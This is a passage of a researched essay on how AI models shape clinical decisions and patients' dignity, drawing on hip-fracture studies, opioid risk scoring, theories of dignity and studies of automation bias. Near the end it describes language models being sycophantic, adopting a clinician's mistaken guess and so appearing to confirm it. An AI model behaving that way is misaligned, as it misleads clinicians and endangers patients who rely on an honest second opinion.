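# Keeping clinical decisions human-centred and protecting patients' dignity when AI models advise

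## How AI models enter clinical decisions, and what deliberation means

Hospitals and medical practices now use AI models, programs that have learned patterns from large datasets, to mark suspicious areas on scans, estimate a patient's risk of dying, suggest treatments, answer doctors' questions and write up consultations. Developers generally leave the final decision to a doctor or nurse, who reviews the model's output and stays responsible for the patient. But the model has often already shaped the information that the clinician and patient use to decide. Researchers in medicine, ethics and psychology are studying how this affects the clinician's reasoning and the patient's part in the decision.

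In an invented case, a woman of 84 breaks her hip in the nursing home where she lives. She has severe heart failure, eats little, and for the past year has walked only with someone holding her arm. She has told the staff more than once that she does not want to go back to hospital. In the emergency department, a model processes her record and recommends surgery. Surgery may be right for her, or she may be better off in her own bed with strong pain relief and her family nearby, where she would probably die within weeks.

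The model in this example is invented, but frail patients with broken hips and their families do face the choice between surgery and comfort care. Loggers, Willems and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Quality of Life After Nonoperative or Operative Management*, followed 172 such patients from nursing homes at 25 Dutch hospitals. After a structured conversation about both options, 88 patients or their families chose care without surgery and 84 chose an operation. Within 30 days, 83% of the patients who went without surgery had died, against 25% of those who had it. Yet median satisfaction with the treatment was 8 out of 10 in both groups, and relatives' and nurses' ratings of quality of life without surgery stayed within the margin the investigators had set in advance for calling it no worse. Of the 66 surgical patients who could get around before the fracture, only 19 could do so again.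 After a week, 88% of the patients without surgery were in pain, against 67% of those who had it. Because patients chose their treatment, the two groups may have differed from the start, and by the second week only 20 of the 88 patients without surgery were left to rate. The study supports the modest conclusion that an informed family can reasonably prefer comfort.

A model could easily still recommend surgery. If it is trained on past decisions, it will reproduce past practice. *Machine learning-based prediction of short- and long-term mortality for shared decision-making* (Dijkstra, Parsons and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national registry in which 96% of 74,396 patients aged 70 or over had an operation. A model trained to maximise 30-day survival will probably recommend surgery too. Either model could score very well on the measure its developers chose.

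### Three questions

In a 1979 essay, Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician and philosopher of medicine, divided clinical judgement into three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient (Klein, 2006, *Clinical Experts as Moral Agents*).

An examination and an X-ray show that the woman's hip is broken. Trials and registries help establish what can be done. Surgeons can replace the joint or fix it with metal, or the team can leave the bone alone and treat the pain. What should be done depends on what the patient wants medicine to achieve. Klein gives the examples of a patient who accepts a risky procedure in the hope of living to see a grandchild born, and one who would rather have fewer and more comfortable days at home. Even if these two patients had the same fracture, heart condition and age, the right treatment for each would differ, so a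 calculation based only on those facts could not be right for both, however accurately it predicted survival.

Someone could also enter the patient's wishes as data, but would first have to find out what they are, and a person in pain in an emergency department may not have worked them out. Parsons, Adams and Engelberts (2025), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems as a Patient-Power-Up*, use the elderly hip-fracture patient as their example and argue that talking with clinicians and family often helps people understand what they value. Patients therefore partly form their wishes during the conversation.

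In clinical deliberation, clinician and patient weigh the evidence, the circumstances and the patient's values to decide what should be done. In shared decision-making, they compare the options and choose according to what matters to the patient. *Satisfaction regarding shared decision-making for operative and non-operative hip fracture treatment* (Oosterwijk, Zeelenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: staff tell the patient and family that they have a part in the choice, go through the options, ask about their preferences, and decide together with them. The researchers interviewed one patient and 79 relatives or other representatives after such conversations in 14 Dutch hospitals. In 52 of the 80 cases, the decision had been against surgery. The hospitals had selected very frail patients, so this figure is not directly comparable with the registry's 96%, but it does suggest that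 many families decide against surgery when staff ask them properly.

Pellegrino held that the aim of healing this particular patient shapes all three questions, but Klein finds it hard to see how an aim could alter the calculations behind a diagnosis. The woman's wishes affect how far to investigate, though not whether the bone is broken. A detailed heart scan to judge her fitness for an anaesthetic is worth the discomfort if she might have the operation, and pointless if she has already refused it. So a hospital can hand parts of the diagnostic work to a machine without loss, but someone still has to decide which investigations serve the patient and when to stop.

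The third question calls for *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom, which means seeing what matters in a particular situation and acting well when no rule settles the matter. *From data to meaning* (Alves and Alves, 2025) draws on Aristotle, who distinguished it from scientific knowledge and technical skill. Knowing the death rate after hip fracture is scientific knowledge, and fixing the joint is technical skill. A good doctor uses practical wisdom to notice that the woman goes quiet whenever her son mentions the operation, and to decide to ask her about it alone. Aristotle thought people acquire this wisdom by handling one case after another and reflecting on how each went, which is why Alves and Alves worry about tools that take the cases away.

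They also hold that this kind of judgement is irreducibly human. That is a strong claim now that language models can discuss a patient's values fluently, and a weaker one is enough to support the argument for deliberation. Even if a model were told everything about the woman and wrote a wise paragraph about her, someone would still have to learn those things from her, find out whether she recognised herself in the paragraph, and answer to her and her family for what followed.

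### The routes by which a model enters

A model's output is whatever it presents to a clinician or patient, whether a flag, score, recommendation, summary or drafted note. Algorithmic mediation means that the model shapes what either of them sees, considers or chooses, whether or not it makes the final decision. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that clinical AI includes different kinds of systems, and that the clinician's task of interpretation changes with the kind used. One way to distinguish these systems is by what the clinician no longer does first-hand.

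**Image flags.** Software can process the woman's X-ray and draw a box around the break before any doctor opens the image. The doctor still examines the X-ray, but with a prompt about where to look. To find a second break outside the box, such as a crack in the pelvis, the doctor has to search the rest of the image as carefully as if there were no box. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without checking it enough, and so to act on its errors or miss what it misses. It also occurs outside imaging. *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which doctors who saw an AI's classification of patients failed to notice that a treatment had no effect.

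**Risk scores.** A score replaces the clinician's estimate of the patient's likely outcome. The Dutch model gives the probability of death within 30 days, 90 days and a year. Dijkstra and colleagues built it from ten facts: age, sex, general fitness for anaesthesia, living situation, mobility, dementia, risk of malnutrition, dependence in daily life, osteoporosis and the side of the fracture. None of the ten records what the patient wants. The model ranks patients by risk fairly well. Given one patient who died within 30 days and one who did not, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 82% of the time. It is much less reliable at predicting whether a particular patient will die. If patients are flagged at a predicted risk of 10% or more, the model catches 77% of those who die within 30 days but also flags 28% of those who survive. Since only about 9% die, roughly one in five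 flagged patients dies.

Dijkstra and colleagues write that a very high estimate of mortality may point towards comfort care and a low one towards surgery, but that the use of a middling one is unclear. In *Reply regarding*, their answer to a critic, Dijkstra, Parsons and colleagues (2026) agree that mortality is only one part of what matters and suggest that the score can start a conversation about the rest. Used this way, a score may prompt a conversation that would otherwise not have happened.

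**Treatment recommendations.** The invented model now also recommends surgery. The clinician agrees or disagrees with that one option instead of drawing up several and comparing them. Parsons and colleagues warn that a system can marginalise patients by presenting a single option as inherently superior. The recommendation appears to answer Pellegrino's second question, about what can be done, but in effect it also answers the third, based on whatever goal the developers built in rather than the woman's own.

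**Answers from language models.** Clinicians use large language models (LLMs), which produce text, much as they would consult a well-read colleague. A doctor who asks one how to manage a hip fracture in a patient with severe heart failure gets an answer without having searched the literature or worked out the plan from the beginning. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested such systems on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Omissions are hard to catch by reading because everything on the page may be correct, so the reader has to think of what is missing.

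The same work does not support simply returning doctors to unaided judgement. In a randomised study of 101 general physicians, Wu and colleagues found that those with access to an LLM wrote better management plans than those without. Even the assisted physicians scored below many of the AI systems working alone, and they often left out good suggestions the model had made. Where doctors used the chat, they averaged 1.8 exchanges per case, which is closer to looking something up than to discussing it.

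**Notes and summaries.** "Ambient" tools record a consultation and draft the note, while others condense a long record into a page. The clinician gives up a less visible task, either choosing what was important in what the patient said or reading the record itself. The woman's remark about not going back to hospital is in a nursing-home entry from last winter. If the summary omits it, the surgeon may never know to ask about it, even though no one would say the summary had made a decision.

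### How many clinicians use these tools, and for what

Text tools of this last kind are among the most common. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, and its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reported that 81% use AI at work. That figure includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. A firmer figure is the 72% who named at least one use of their own, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

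| Use in practice, US physicians | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' records | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

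Help with diagnosis, probably the use most people picture, comes last of the seven. Debates about whether a machine should diagnose therefore leave out much of the mediation that already happens.

Companies that serve this market report heavier use. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 52% of doctors and 44% of nurses use generative AI daily. Doximity, an online network for doctors, found 29% using voice-based documentation tools in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical question-answering tool, estimates that 40% of US doctors use it every day (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). These firms benefit from reporting high use, and they measure different things, so the upward trend is more trustworthy than any single percentage. *Study* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays a Harvard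 Gazette report that 556,200 doctors are using AI and that many ask it about matters outside their expertise. A model can help doctors most with such questions, but they are also least able to spot its mistakes there.

Many doctors are concerned that using AI could lead to deskilling, the loss through disuse of an ability a clinician once had. In the AMA's survey, 88% expressed at least mild concern about loss of skills, and 70% were somewhat or very concerned about today's students and trainees. These figures don't measure actual loss. Alves and Alves suggest that experienced clinicians may keep all their factual knowledge but lose the habit of deliberating, because they have fewer occasions to do it.

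### What makes a decision human-centred

A decision is human-centred when the patient's own situation and values count in it, and an identifiable person weighs them and answers for the result. Most hospitals can identify who is responsible. But suppose the surgeon opens the record at the end of a long shift and finds the boxed fracture, a 30-day risk of 20%, the recommendation and a consent note already drafted. The surgeon reads for under a minute and signs. The surgeon can be held responsible if something goes wrong, but nobody has weighed the woman's situation and values or given her a hearing. Respect for her dignity, meaning her worth and standing as a person, would require that hearing, among other things.

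Wu and colleagues observe that models cannot reliably signal when they are uncertain, yet developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that including a human as a technical step in the process is not enough oversight, because the clinician also needs room to interpret the output for the particular patient and the authority to set it aside. Their argument is philosophical, so it can establish what a responsible clinician would need but not how often clinicians go without it.

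A clinician can follow a model's recommendation and still make a human-centred decision. The surgeon might talk with the woman, learn that she fears pain more than hospital, and operate as the model recommended. A decision made without a model is not human-centred if the surgeon operates only because that is what everyone does. The systematic review *Epidemiology, patient outcome and complications after non‐operative management of hip fracture* found "unexplained and probably unwarranted variation" in how often hip fractures go without surgery, which gives little reason to think that patients' wishes were deciding the treatment. Omeljančiuk and colleagues insist on the clinician's authority, but they also argue that where evidence shows a tool reduces error in a given task, a clinician who declines to use it without good reason fails the patient.

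## What respect for a patient's dignity requires

A surgeon who approves a model's recommendation for a woman with a broken hip in under a minute may still have chosen the right operation. If the surgeon has wronged her, the wrong lies in how the surgeon treated her when making the decision, regardless of how her hip heals. Many writers on medical ethics would call this a failure to respect her dignity, but they disagree about what dignity is and whom it protects.

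### Accounts of dignity

The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that everything has either a price or a dignity. An equivalent can replace something that has a price, but nothing can replace a person, because a person can reason about how to act. Nobody may therefore treat a person merely as a means. Hospitals do use patients as means when trainees practise on them or developers build models from their records, but on Kant's view this wrongs nobody as long as the hospital also treats each patient as someone with purposes of her own. A risk score makes those purposes easy to forget, because two patients with the same inputs get the same number, and a clinician who goes no further than the number treats them as interchangeable.

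Omeljančiuk and colleagues draw on Kant and on two thinkers who locate dignity in a relationship. For Pellegrino, illness is an "ontological assault" on a person's freedom and identity as well as the body. The clinician answers it with an "act of profession", a public promise to use medical knowledge for the good of the sick. Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher, described the human face as naked and destitute, and held that whoever meets another person's suffering has a responsibility to respond. On this view, people honour a patient's dignity by responding to her, which takes more than calculating correctly about her. Omeljančiuk and colleagues conclude that a program can process signs of distress but cannot receive them as a call for help. A hospital that delegated the response to a program would leave the patient with nobody to entrust herself to.

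That conclusion applies to less of medicine than it may seem to. Pathologists examine tissue from people they never meet, and hardly anyone thinks this insults the patient. A program that does the same work need not insult the patient either. On the relational account, care is objectionable when no one meets the patient, or when the person who does has no time to respond.

Other researchers started from what people say about how they are treated. Nora Jacobson interviewed people in Toronto and distinguished human dignity, which everyone always has, from social dignity, which other people's behaviour can build up or damage. Her interviewees described the damage done by being dismissed, labelled and disregarded. Harvey Chochinov, a Canadian psychiatrist, built a model of dignity from interviews with people dying of cancer. One of its elements is "care tenor", the attitude that others convey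 when looking after someone. Chochinov also proposed that clinicians ask each patient what a clinician should know about them as a person to give them the best care.

In Catholic teaching, everyone has the same dignity because God created them, and neither illness nor loss of reason reduces it. Leo XIV's October address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), drew on *Magnifica humanitas*, the encyclical on AI he had issued in May. The encyclical denies that AI systems experience joy and pain or know from within what responsibility means. Leo XIV warns against giving them legal personality, which could leave people who are harmed dealing with a faceless entity. He also warns that putting someone on a list of suspects or in a border-control database can reduce that person to a piece of data. Neither example is medical, but a high-risk flag in a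 patient's record can have much the same effect. The encyclical also treats access to the benefits of innovation, including care, as part of justice, so a hospital does not satisfy it by keeping models out if patients then go without care that a model would have made possible.

### Whether the word adds anything

Ruth Macklin, an American bioethicist, argued in a 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal* that dignity is a useless concept. She held that appeals to it are either vague or restate the existing principle of respect for persons and their autonomy, which already requires clinicians to obtain informed consent, protect confidentiality and avoid discrimination and abuse. If dignity means no more than respect for autonomy, it is enough to ask whether the patient made a free and informed choice.

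Imagine another resident of the nursing home, a man with advanced dementia, who has also broken his hip. He cannot follow a conversation about surgery, he never recorded any wishes and he has no family. Two doctors stand at the end of his bed and discuss his risk score while he cries out and pulls at the blanket, and then they leave. They have treated him badly, even if they reached the right decision about his hip. Respect for autonomy in the narrow sense does not explain why, because he cannot make a choice for them to override.

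Macklin can answer that respect for persons in her sense also forbids abuse, and she could add that the doctors owed him comfort. But her principle would then include duties towards someone who cannot choose, which are the duties other writers mean when they speak of dignity, so the dispute would be mostly about a word. The philosopher Suzy Killmister gave a different reply in 2010, arguing that people have standards for their own conduct and that others can injure them by making it impossible to live up to those standards. This might explain why it is wrong to leave a once fastidious man half-dressed in a corridor, though it explains less about the treatment of a newborn baby.

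The man with dementia is also a test case for the other accounts of dignity. Kant grounded dignity in reason, so his followers need a further argument to include a patient who can no longer reason. Pellegrino and Levinas need no such argument, because they hold that helplessness itself creates obligations in others, and Catholic teaching includes him from the start. A model might predict what he would have wanted, but someone would still have to sit with him and calm him.

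### From the group to the patient

Models can injure a patient's dignity in several ways. The simplest occurs when someone treats a model's statistical prediction as a fact about the patient and looks no further. Developers find features associated with an outcome in past patients, and the model gives a new patient a number that reflects what happened to people who shared her features. This method is sound in itself, and doctors reason similarly when they apply the results of a trial. But Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that nobody may draw conclusions about an individual from population data without considering that patient's particular situation and values.

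Most of the hip patients the Dutch model flags survive the first month, so a surgeon who thinks of each of them as dying is usually wrong. To do better, the surgeon has to find out what the model's ten inputs leave out, such as how fast this patient recovered from pneumonia last spring or how badly she wants to walk again.

### Opioid risk scores and disbelief

Giorgia Pozzi, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that a model can cause doctors to disbelieve patients unjustly. Her central case is a woman named Kathryn, whom an American hospital discharged in July 2020 while she was still in a precarious state. Kathryn knew she had never misused drugs, but staff told her that she might not realise how high some of the risk scores in her chart were. Pharmacies then refused to serve her too.

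The scores came from NarxCare, a commercial product. US states keep databases of the opioids and other controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, and NarxCare turns a patient's entries into scores, including an overdose risk score from 000 to 999. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, describe how the developers built it. The developers compared more than 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who had died of an unintentional overdose with 500,000 people of matching age and gender who had received controlled drugs and had not died of an overdose. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula that weights each feature by how well it separates the two groups. The features include the total opioid dose over the past year or two and the number of different prescribers and pharmacies.

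The score therefore reflects how closely a patient's prescription record resembles the records of people who died. It does not measure honesty, but the doctor sees it while deciding whether to believe the patient. A patient with a severe and lasting disease may well have a high total dose, and one whose doctor retires or whose pharmacy runs out of stock will have more prescribers or pharmacies on her record.

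Pozzi's explanation relies on the British philosopher Miranda Fricker's account of testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker less credence than she deserves because of prejudice about who she is. Since hearers often cannot check what a stranger tells them, they go by outward signs, which Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness. In seventeenth-century England, being a gentleman was one. A doctor treating a broken bone hardly needs such a marker, because the X-ray confirms the patient's account. With chronic pain there may be nothing to see, and the patient's word is the main evidence. The stigma of addiction already counts against people who ask for opioids. A score that looks objective then becomes the marker, and a high one lowers the patient's credibility before she has spoken. If she says she has never misused drugs, the doctor already has a reason to discount it.

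In one study that Pozzi cites, clinicians reported declining to prescribe to new patients with worrying database profiles unless the condition was acute and verifiable. That exception fits her account, since doctors can confirm such conditions without relying on the patient's word. Doctors also have a reason to be cautious, because the authorities can take legal action against those they label overprescribers. A colleague may notice a single doctor's prejudice and step in, but when hospitals and pharmacies use the same score, persuading one doctor does not help the patient with the next.

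Bamboo Health disputes much of this. According to its *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, the score does not predict whether anyone will overdose, and clinicians should never use it as the sole justification for refusing a drug. More than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use the product, so it matters a good deal whether busy staff follow that advice. Pozzi lists criminal history among the inputs and argues that it penalises minorities, whom the police watch more closely. Bamboo Health says NarxCare has never contained such data. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, quotes promotional material saying that the model "may include" it, but the inputs that Wang and colleagues took from the company's 2023 documentation do not include criminal history. Pozzi's point about credibility holds whether or not the model uses it.

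Outsiders cannot easily tell how much to trust the score. Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the model from its published description, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. The company had reported a precision (the share of flagged patients who really have the outcome) of 0.75, while the rebuilt models ranged from 0.01 to 0.32. The comparison is rough because the company trained its model on overdose deaths, whereas Wang and colleagues had to use treatment for opioid addiction or diagnosis codes as the outcome. They do not claim that the company's figure is wrong, only that independent researchers cannot find out why their own figures are so much lower.

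Pozzi's critics question what follows from cases like Kathryn's. Burns, in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, points out that doctors already disbelieve patients because of their sex or race, without any model. Nobody can look up what biases a doctor had on a particular afternoon, but people can inspect, test and correct a well-made model. Burns concedes that current opioid scores may not be rigorous in this sense, and the trouble Wang and colleagues had reproducing one supports this.

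Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, disputes the charge of testimonial injustice. In Fricker's sense, testimonial injustice requires prejudice, and a doctor who relies too heavily on a score may be reasoning badly without being prejudiced against anyone. It is also not always unjust to discount what people say. Hummel borrows the example of airline passengers, who have a strong interest in a safe flight but no claim to a say in how the pilot flies. If a validated model is more accurate than the people who disagree with it, giving their views less weight may be the right response to the evidence. Presuming injustice without showing it could then keep a useful tool from patients.

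Hummel is right that the charge of prejudice needs evidence, and notes that systematic studies are lacking. But the comparison with passengers suits pain less well, because a patient knows how much it hurts and whether she has taken her tablets as prescribed, and the doctor has no better source for either. She may lie, and Pozzi accepts that a doctor with good grounds may disbelieve her. A doctor who fears an overdose may also listen carefully and still refuse, since the score is based on thousands of real deaths. But the doctor owes her a hearing before deciding, whether or not anyone is shown to have been prejudiced.

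Low scores can do the same harm. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a hypothetical patient who comes to a psychiatric emergency department with suicidal thoughts and asks for treatment. Based on an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, a model predicts that the patient is unlikely to need acute care, and the patient is sent back to outpatient care. The article acknowledges that urgent care may not have been right for this patient, but a clinician should have examined the patient to find out.

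### Other people's values, and nobody to explain them

The overdose score also contains a judgement about what matters. Its developers chose death from overdose as the outcome, so the score does not count the suffering of a patient who goes without pain relief. That may be a sensible choice for a tool meant to draw attention to overdose. But if a clinician treats a high score as a medical finding that settles what to do, the patient's wish to have her pain treated looks like a failure to understand the danger, when she may understand it and weigh it differently.

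Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, calls a related process "automated hermeneutical appropriation", in which the system's interpretation of a patient displaces her own. Kathryn came to hospital in pain, and her chart described her as likely to misuse drugs. Hummel takes the idea seriously, but adds that once people have settled on a category or outcome, using a model to track it is not mysterious. That seems right for a fracture, which practically every patient wants found. It is less convincing where patients disagree about which outcome to pursue, as the two hip-fracture groups in the Dutch study did.

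A patient who disagrees with a decision needs someone she can discuss it with. If her doctor says only that her score was high, she knows what caused the decision but has no reason she can answer. If the doctor says instead that three prescribers in two months looked worrying, she can explain that two of them were covering for the third. Bamboo Health says it gives its clients the inputs and their weights, but patients cannot open NarxCare. They can request their prescription data from the state and ask it to correct mistakes. They can also take up a refusal with their doctor, the state's administrator or the medical board. These routes are useful when the record is wrong but less so when the doctor has misread an accurate record, especially if the patient needs pain relief that night.

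A model that showed its reasoning would help the doctor explain a decision, but a person would still be needed. As Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue, an accurate prediction does not by itself justify giving a particular patient a particular treatment. Doctors often cannot fully explain their own hunches either, but a patient can ask them to try, and they have to answer for what they say.

### How people feel about it

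If these arguments are right, people might feel less respected when a machine decides about them. Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Medical AI and human dignity*. They recruited 743 adults in North America through an online panel and asked the 478 who passed attention checks to imagine themselves as the patient in two or three of 20 short invented scenarios. Either a health professional or an "AI healthcare app" made the decision, using the same information. Some scenarios were about diagnosing an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer. In the rest, the patient either did or did not get a kidney or a ventilator. Participants rated on five-point scales how far the decision-maker had dehumanised them and how far it had treated them with respect.

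| Decision | Dehumanising: human | Dehumanising: AI | Respectful: human | Respectful: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition diagnosed | 2.50 | 3.17 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Condition not diagnosed | 2.78 | 3.26 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
| Kidney or ventilator given | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.55 | 3.37 |
| Kidney or ventilator refused | 3.01 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 2.80 |

Participants rated the AI as more dehumanising in every row. They also rated it as less respectful in diagnosis, but when the decision was who should get a kidney or ventilator, the difference in respect could have been due to chance. In those decisions, the outcome mattered more than whether a human or an AI decided. People who got the kidney or ventilator from an AI were more satisfied than people whom a human had refused (3.55 against 2.77). They also rated their treatment as somewhat more respectful (3.37 against 3.06), though this difference was not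 statistically significant.

The written comments are more mixed than the averages. One participant, whose scenario had a human decision-maker, complained of having been "treated as a number in an equation". Another felt respected because the AI app had asked appropriate questions about the symptoms. Some praised the AI for being unbiased.

The study's participants were imagining illness, and the AI in the scenarios decided alone, so the results are weak evidence of how patients would judge a doctor who consults a model and then talks with them. The study also came out before chatbots that can hold long, courteous conversations were widely used, and people may well judge those differently from an app that completes a checklist.

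Surveys of actual patients are scarcer. Formosa and colleagues mention a review in which only three of fourteen studies focused on patients. They also describe a survey of people awaiting a CT or MRI scan, who strongly preferred a physician's opinion to an AI's for most clinical tasks and wanted physicians to supervise any AI that made diagnoses. Other experiments found that people avoided automated care partly because they expected it to miss what was unique about them. Pozzi makes the same complaint about moving too quickly from the group to the patient.

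*Artificial Intelligence in Patient-Centered Care and Macro-, Meso-, and Micro-Level Determinants* (Horvath and Lorincz, 2026) cites a nationally representative US survey in which people were generally optimistic about AI in diagnosis and treatment but worried about misdiagnosis, privacy, cost and losing contact with clinicians. Members of racial and ethnic minorities worried more. Horvath and Lorincz interviewed 20 experts based in Hungary, including clinicians, health care leaders, lawyers and consultants, and identified 20 factors that can make care with AI more or less human. Eight concern policy and infrastructure, five concern how institutions work and seven concern how individuals behave.

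The experts thought AI could make care more human by reducing paperwork and making medical information clearer, but they also feared shorter consultations, less empathy and too much reliance on automation. The same tool could have both effects. If software saves a doctor five minutes on notes, the hospital can give that time to the patient or use it to book more patients. Horvath and Lorincz interviewed no one as a patient, and 20 opinions cannot establish how often hospitals do either. They also point out that dehumanisation is older than AI. Clinicians who face suffering every day sometimes distance themselves from patients to cope, so a tool that lightens their work might reverse some of that dehumanisation.

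How patients feel is important evidence of whether their dignity was respected, but it cannot settle the question alone. A patient may feel well treated by a polite system that has misjudged her, and another who does not get a kidney after a fair hearing may feel insulted. The man with dementia could not have filled in a questionnaire about how he felt.

### Four questions to ask about a decision

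The accounts differ about where dignity comes from, but they agree enough about what it requires to support four practical questions. These questions apply to any decision, whether or not a model contributed to it.

1. **Was the patient heard?** Someone who could still change the decision should have listened to her before making it. Listening does not mean believing everything she says, but a doctor who discounts her account needs a better reason than a number.
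2. **Did anyone consider how she differs from the group?** The clinician should be able to name what the model left out and say whether it matters. Sometimes it will not, and the group's figures are then the best guide available.
3. **Can someone give her reasons?** An identifiable person should be able to explain the decision in terms that she can understand and dispute, including whose idea of a good outcome it served.
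4. **Can she refuse or contest it?** She can do neither properly if nobody has told her that a model was involved. A patient with capacity who refuses surgery has settled the matter. One who contests a refusal of opioids is entitled to a second look, though not necessarily to the drug.

According to Pozzi, Kathryn's hospital failed her on all four questions. The questions need some adapting for the man with dementia. Hearing him means noticing that he is frightened and in pain, and the reasons have to go to someone who can speak and object on his behalf. In an emergency, a team may have to act first and answer most of the questions afterwards. The questions don't cover whether the decision was medically correct. A hospital has to establish that separately, and a model may be the best way to do so.

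## How a model's output changes a clinician's judgement in a single case

Suppose the 84-year-old woman with the broken hip fell onto a loose rug because her heart slowed and she blacked out. The emergency department's model summarises the nursing home's notes and wrongly attributes the fall to the rug. The doctor reads the summary on the way to her bed, intending to check it.

The summary becomes an anchor, a starting point that people adjust too little as they learn more. Because it says the woman tripped, the doctor asks how she landed and where it hurts, but not what she remembers from just before. A trip accounts for the fracture, so the doctor stops looking for other explanations too early, and looks at the routine heart tracing only to judge whether she could stand an anaesthetic. The doctor then asks a language model how to manage an old woman who has tripped and broken her hip. The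 answer is based on the same trip, so the doctor now seems to have two sources for it. When a nurse mentions that the woman's pulse is 38, the doctor puts it down to her heart tablets. Each step looks reasonable at the time, and nobody finds out that she blacked out.

Researchers can rarely observe these steps. Most studies record only the clinician's final answer, which can show that a wrong output changed the answer but not how. A few studies come closer to isolating one step.

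### The search that stops early

When an AI model wrongly reports that an X-ray is normal, the doctor has less reason to keep looking. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, compared radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with and without AI results. Without AI, the radiologists passed 2.7% of abnormal X-rays as normal. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they passed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the experimental condition. They also called more than 80% of normal X-rays abnormal when the AI wrongly reported a finding, compared with 51.4% without AI. That 51.4% is so high that the radiologists were probably not reading as they would at work, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a hospital.

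Wrong advice can remove the doubt that might otherwise lead a doctor to keep looking. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, another pilot study, general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after seeing advice they believed came from an AI. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. In everyday cases, correct advice raised the share of correct diagnoses from 73.6% to 86.8%.

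Stopping early matters most when the model's output leaves something out, as it did in most of the severe errors Wu and colleagues found in language models' advice.

### When the model agrees

Doctors often look for a reason when a model's output contradicts their judgement. If the output matches their judgement, they have no disagreement to explain. When both are wrong, the match can give doctors unwarranted confidence in their judgement, which is called false confirmation.

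Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 11 doctors to diagnose recurrent ear infections in ten children. The doctors answered alone, then after seeing a model's answer, and again after seeing an explanation of that answer. Rosenbacke had set the model to be wrong in 40% of cases. In 22% of the diagnoses, doctor and model were both wrong, and the doctors accepted the model's agreement without question. The explanation led a doctor to reconsider in only one of 48 cases. One doctor said, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning", although the model's agreement was the only sign that the doctor had been right.

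In an article in the same thesis, Rosenbacke and three co-authors estimate that false confirmation affects between 5% and 30% of decisions that doctors make with AI. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite this range as an empirical finding, but Rosenbacke and the co-authors calculated it by multiplying the share of cases the model gets wrong by the share the doctor gets wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, they are both wrong in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of cases. If each is right 90% of the time, the figure is 1%. To reach 30%, the model would have to be right only half the time and the doctor only 40% of the time, and no hospital should be using a model that inaccurate for that task.

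The formula assumes that doctor and model make their mistakes independently, which probably makes the result too low, since a hard case is often hard for both. In a melanoma experiment, 109 doctors judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and later with a model that explained its answers. Multiplying the two error rates predicts that doctor and model would both be wrong in 6.6% of cases. *Reply to* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024), a response to Rosenbacke and two co-authors, reports that both were wrong in 150 of 1,508 cases, or 9.9%, and that the doctor kept the wrong answer in 131 of them.

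The formula counts any two wrong answers as agreement, which is correct when the only choices are melanoma and mole. It may give too high a figure for tasks with dozens of possible diagnoses, because the doctor and the model can give different wrong answers, and the disagreement may make the doctor look again.

The doctors had given their wrong answers before seeing the model's output, so the model did not cause these errors. But when the model agrees with a wrong answer, the patient loses a chance of having it corrected. The counts do not include the doctors' confidence, so they measure how often false confirmation could have occurred rather than how often it did.

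Doctors can reasonably feel surer when a model agrees with them. In the melanoma data, the doctors' first answers were right 66% of the time and the model's 80% of the time. When the two agreed, they were right in 853 of 1,003 cases, or 85%. The philosophers Kempt and Nagel have proposed that a doctor need do nothing more when an AI second opinion confirms the diagnosis. With a possible melanoma, that would leave a 15% chance of error unexamined.

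Agreement deserves even less weight when the doctor's question suggested the answer, as it did when the doctor asking about the hip mentioned a trip. Language models can be sycophantic, adopting the view of the person who asks. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns of a loop in which a clinician's mistaken guess steers the model's answer, and that confident answer then seems to confirm the guess.

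### When results contradict the model

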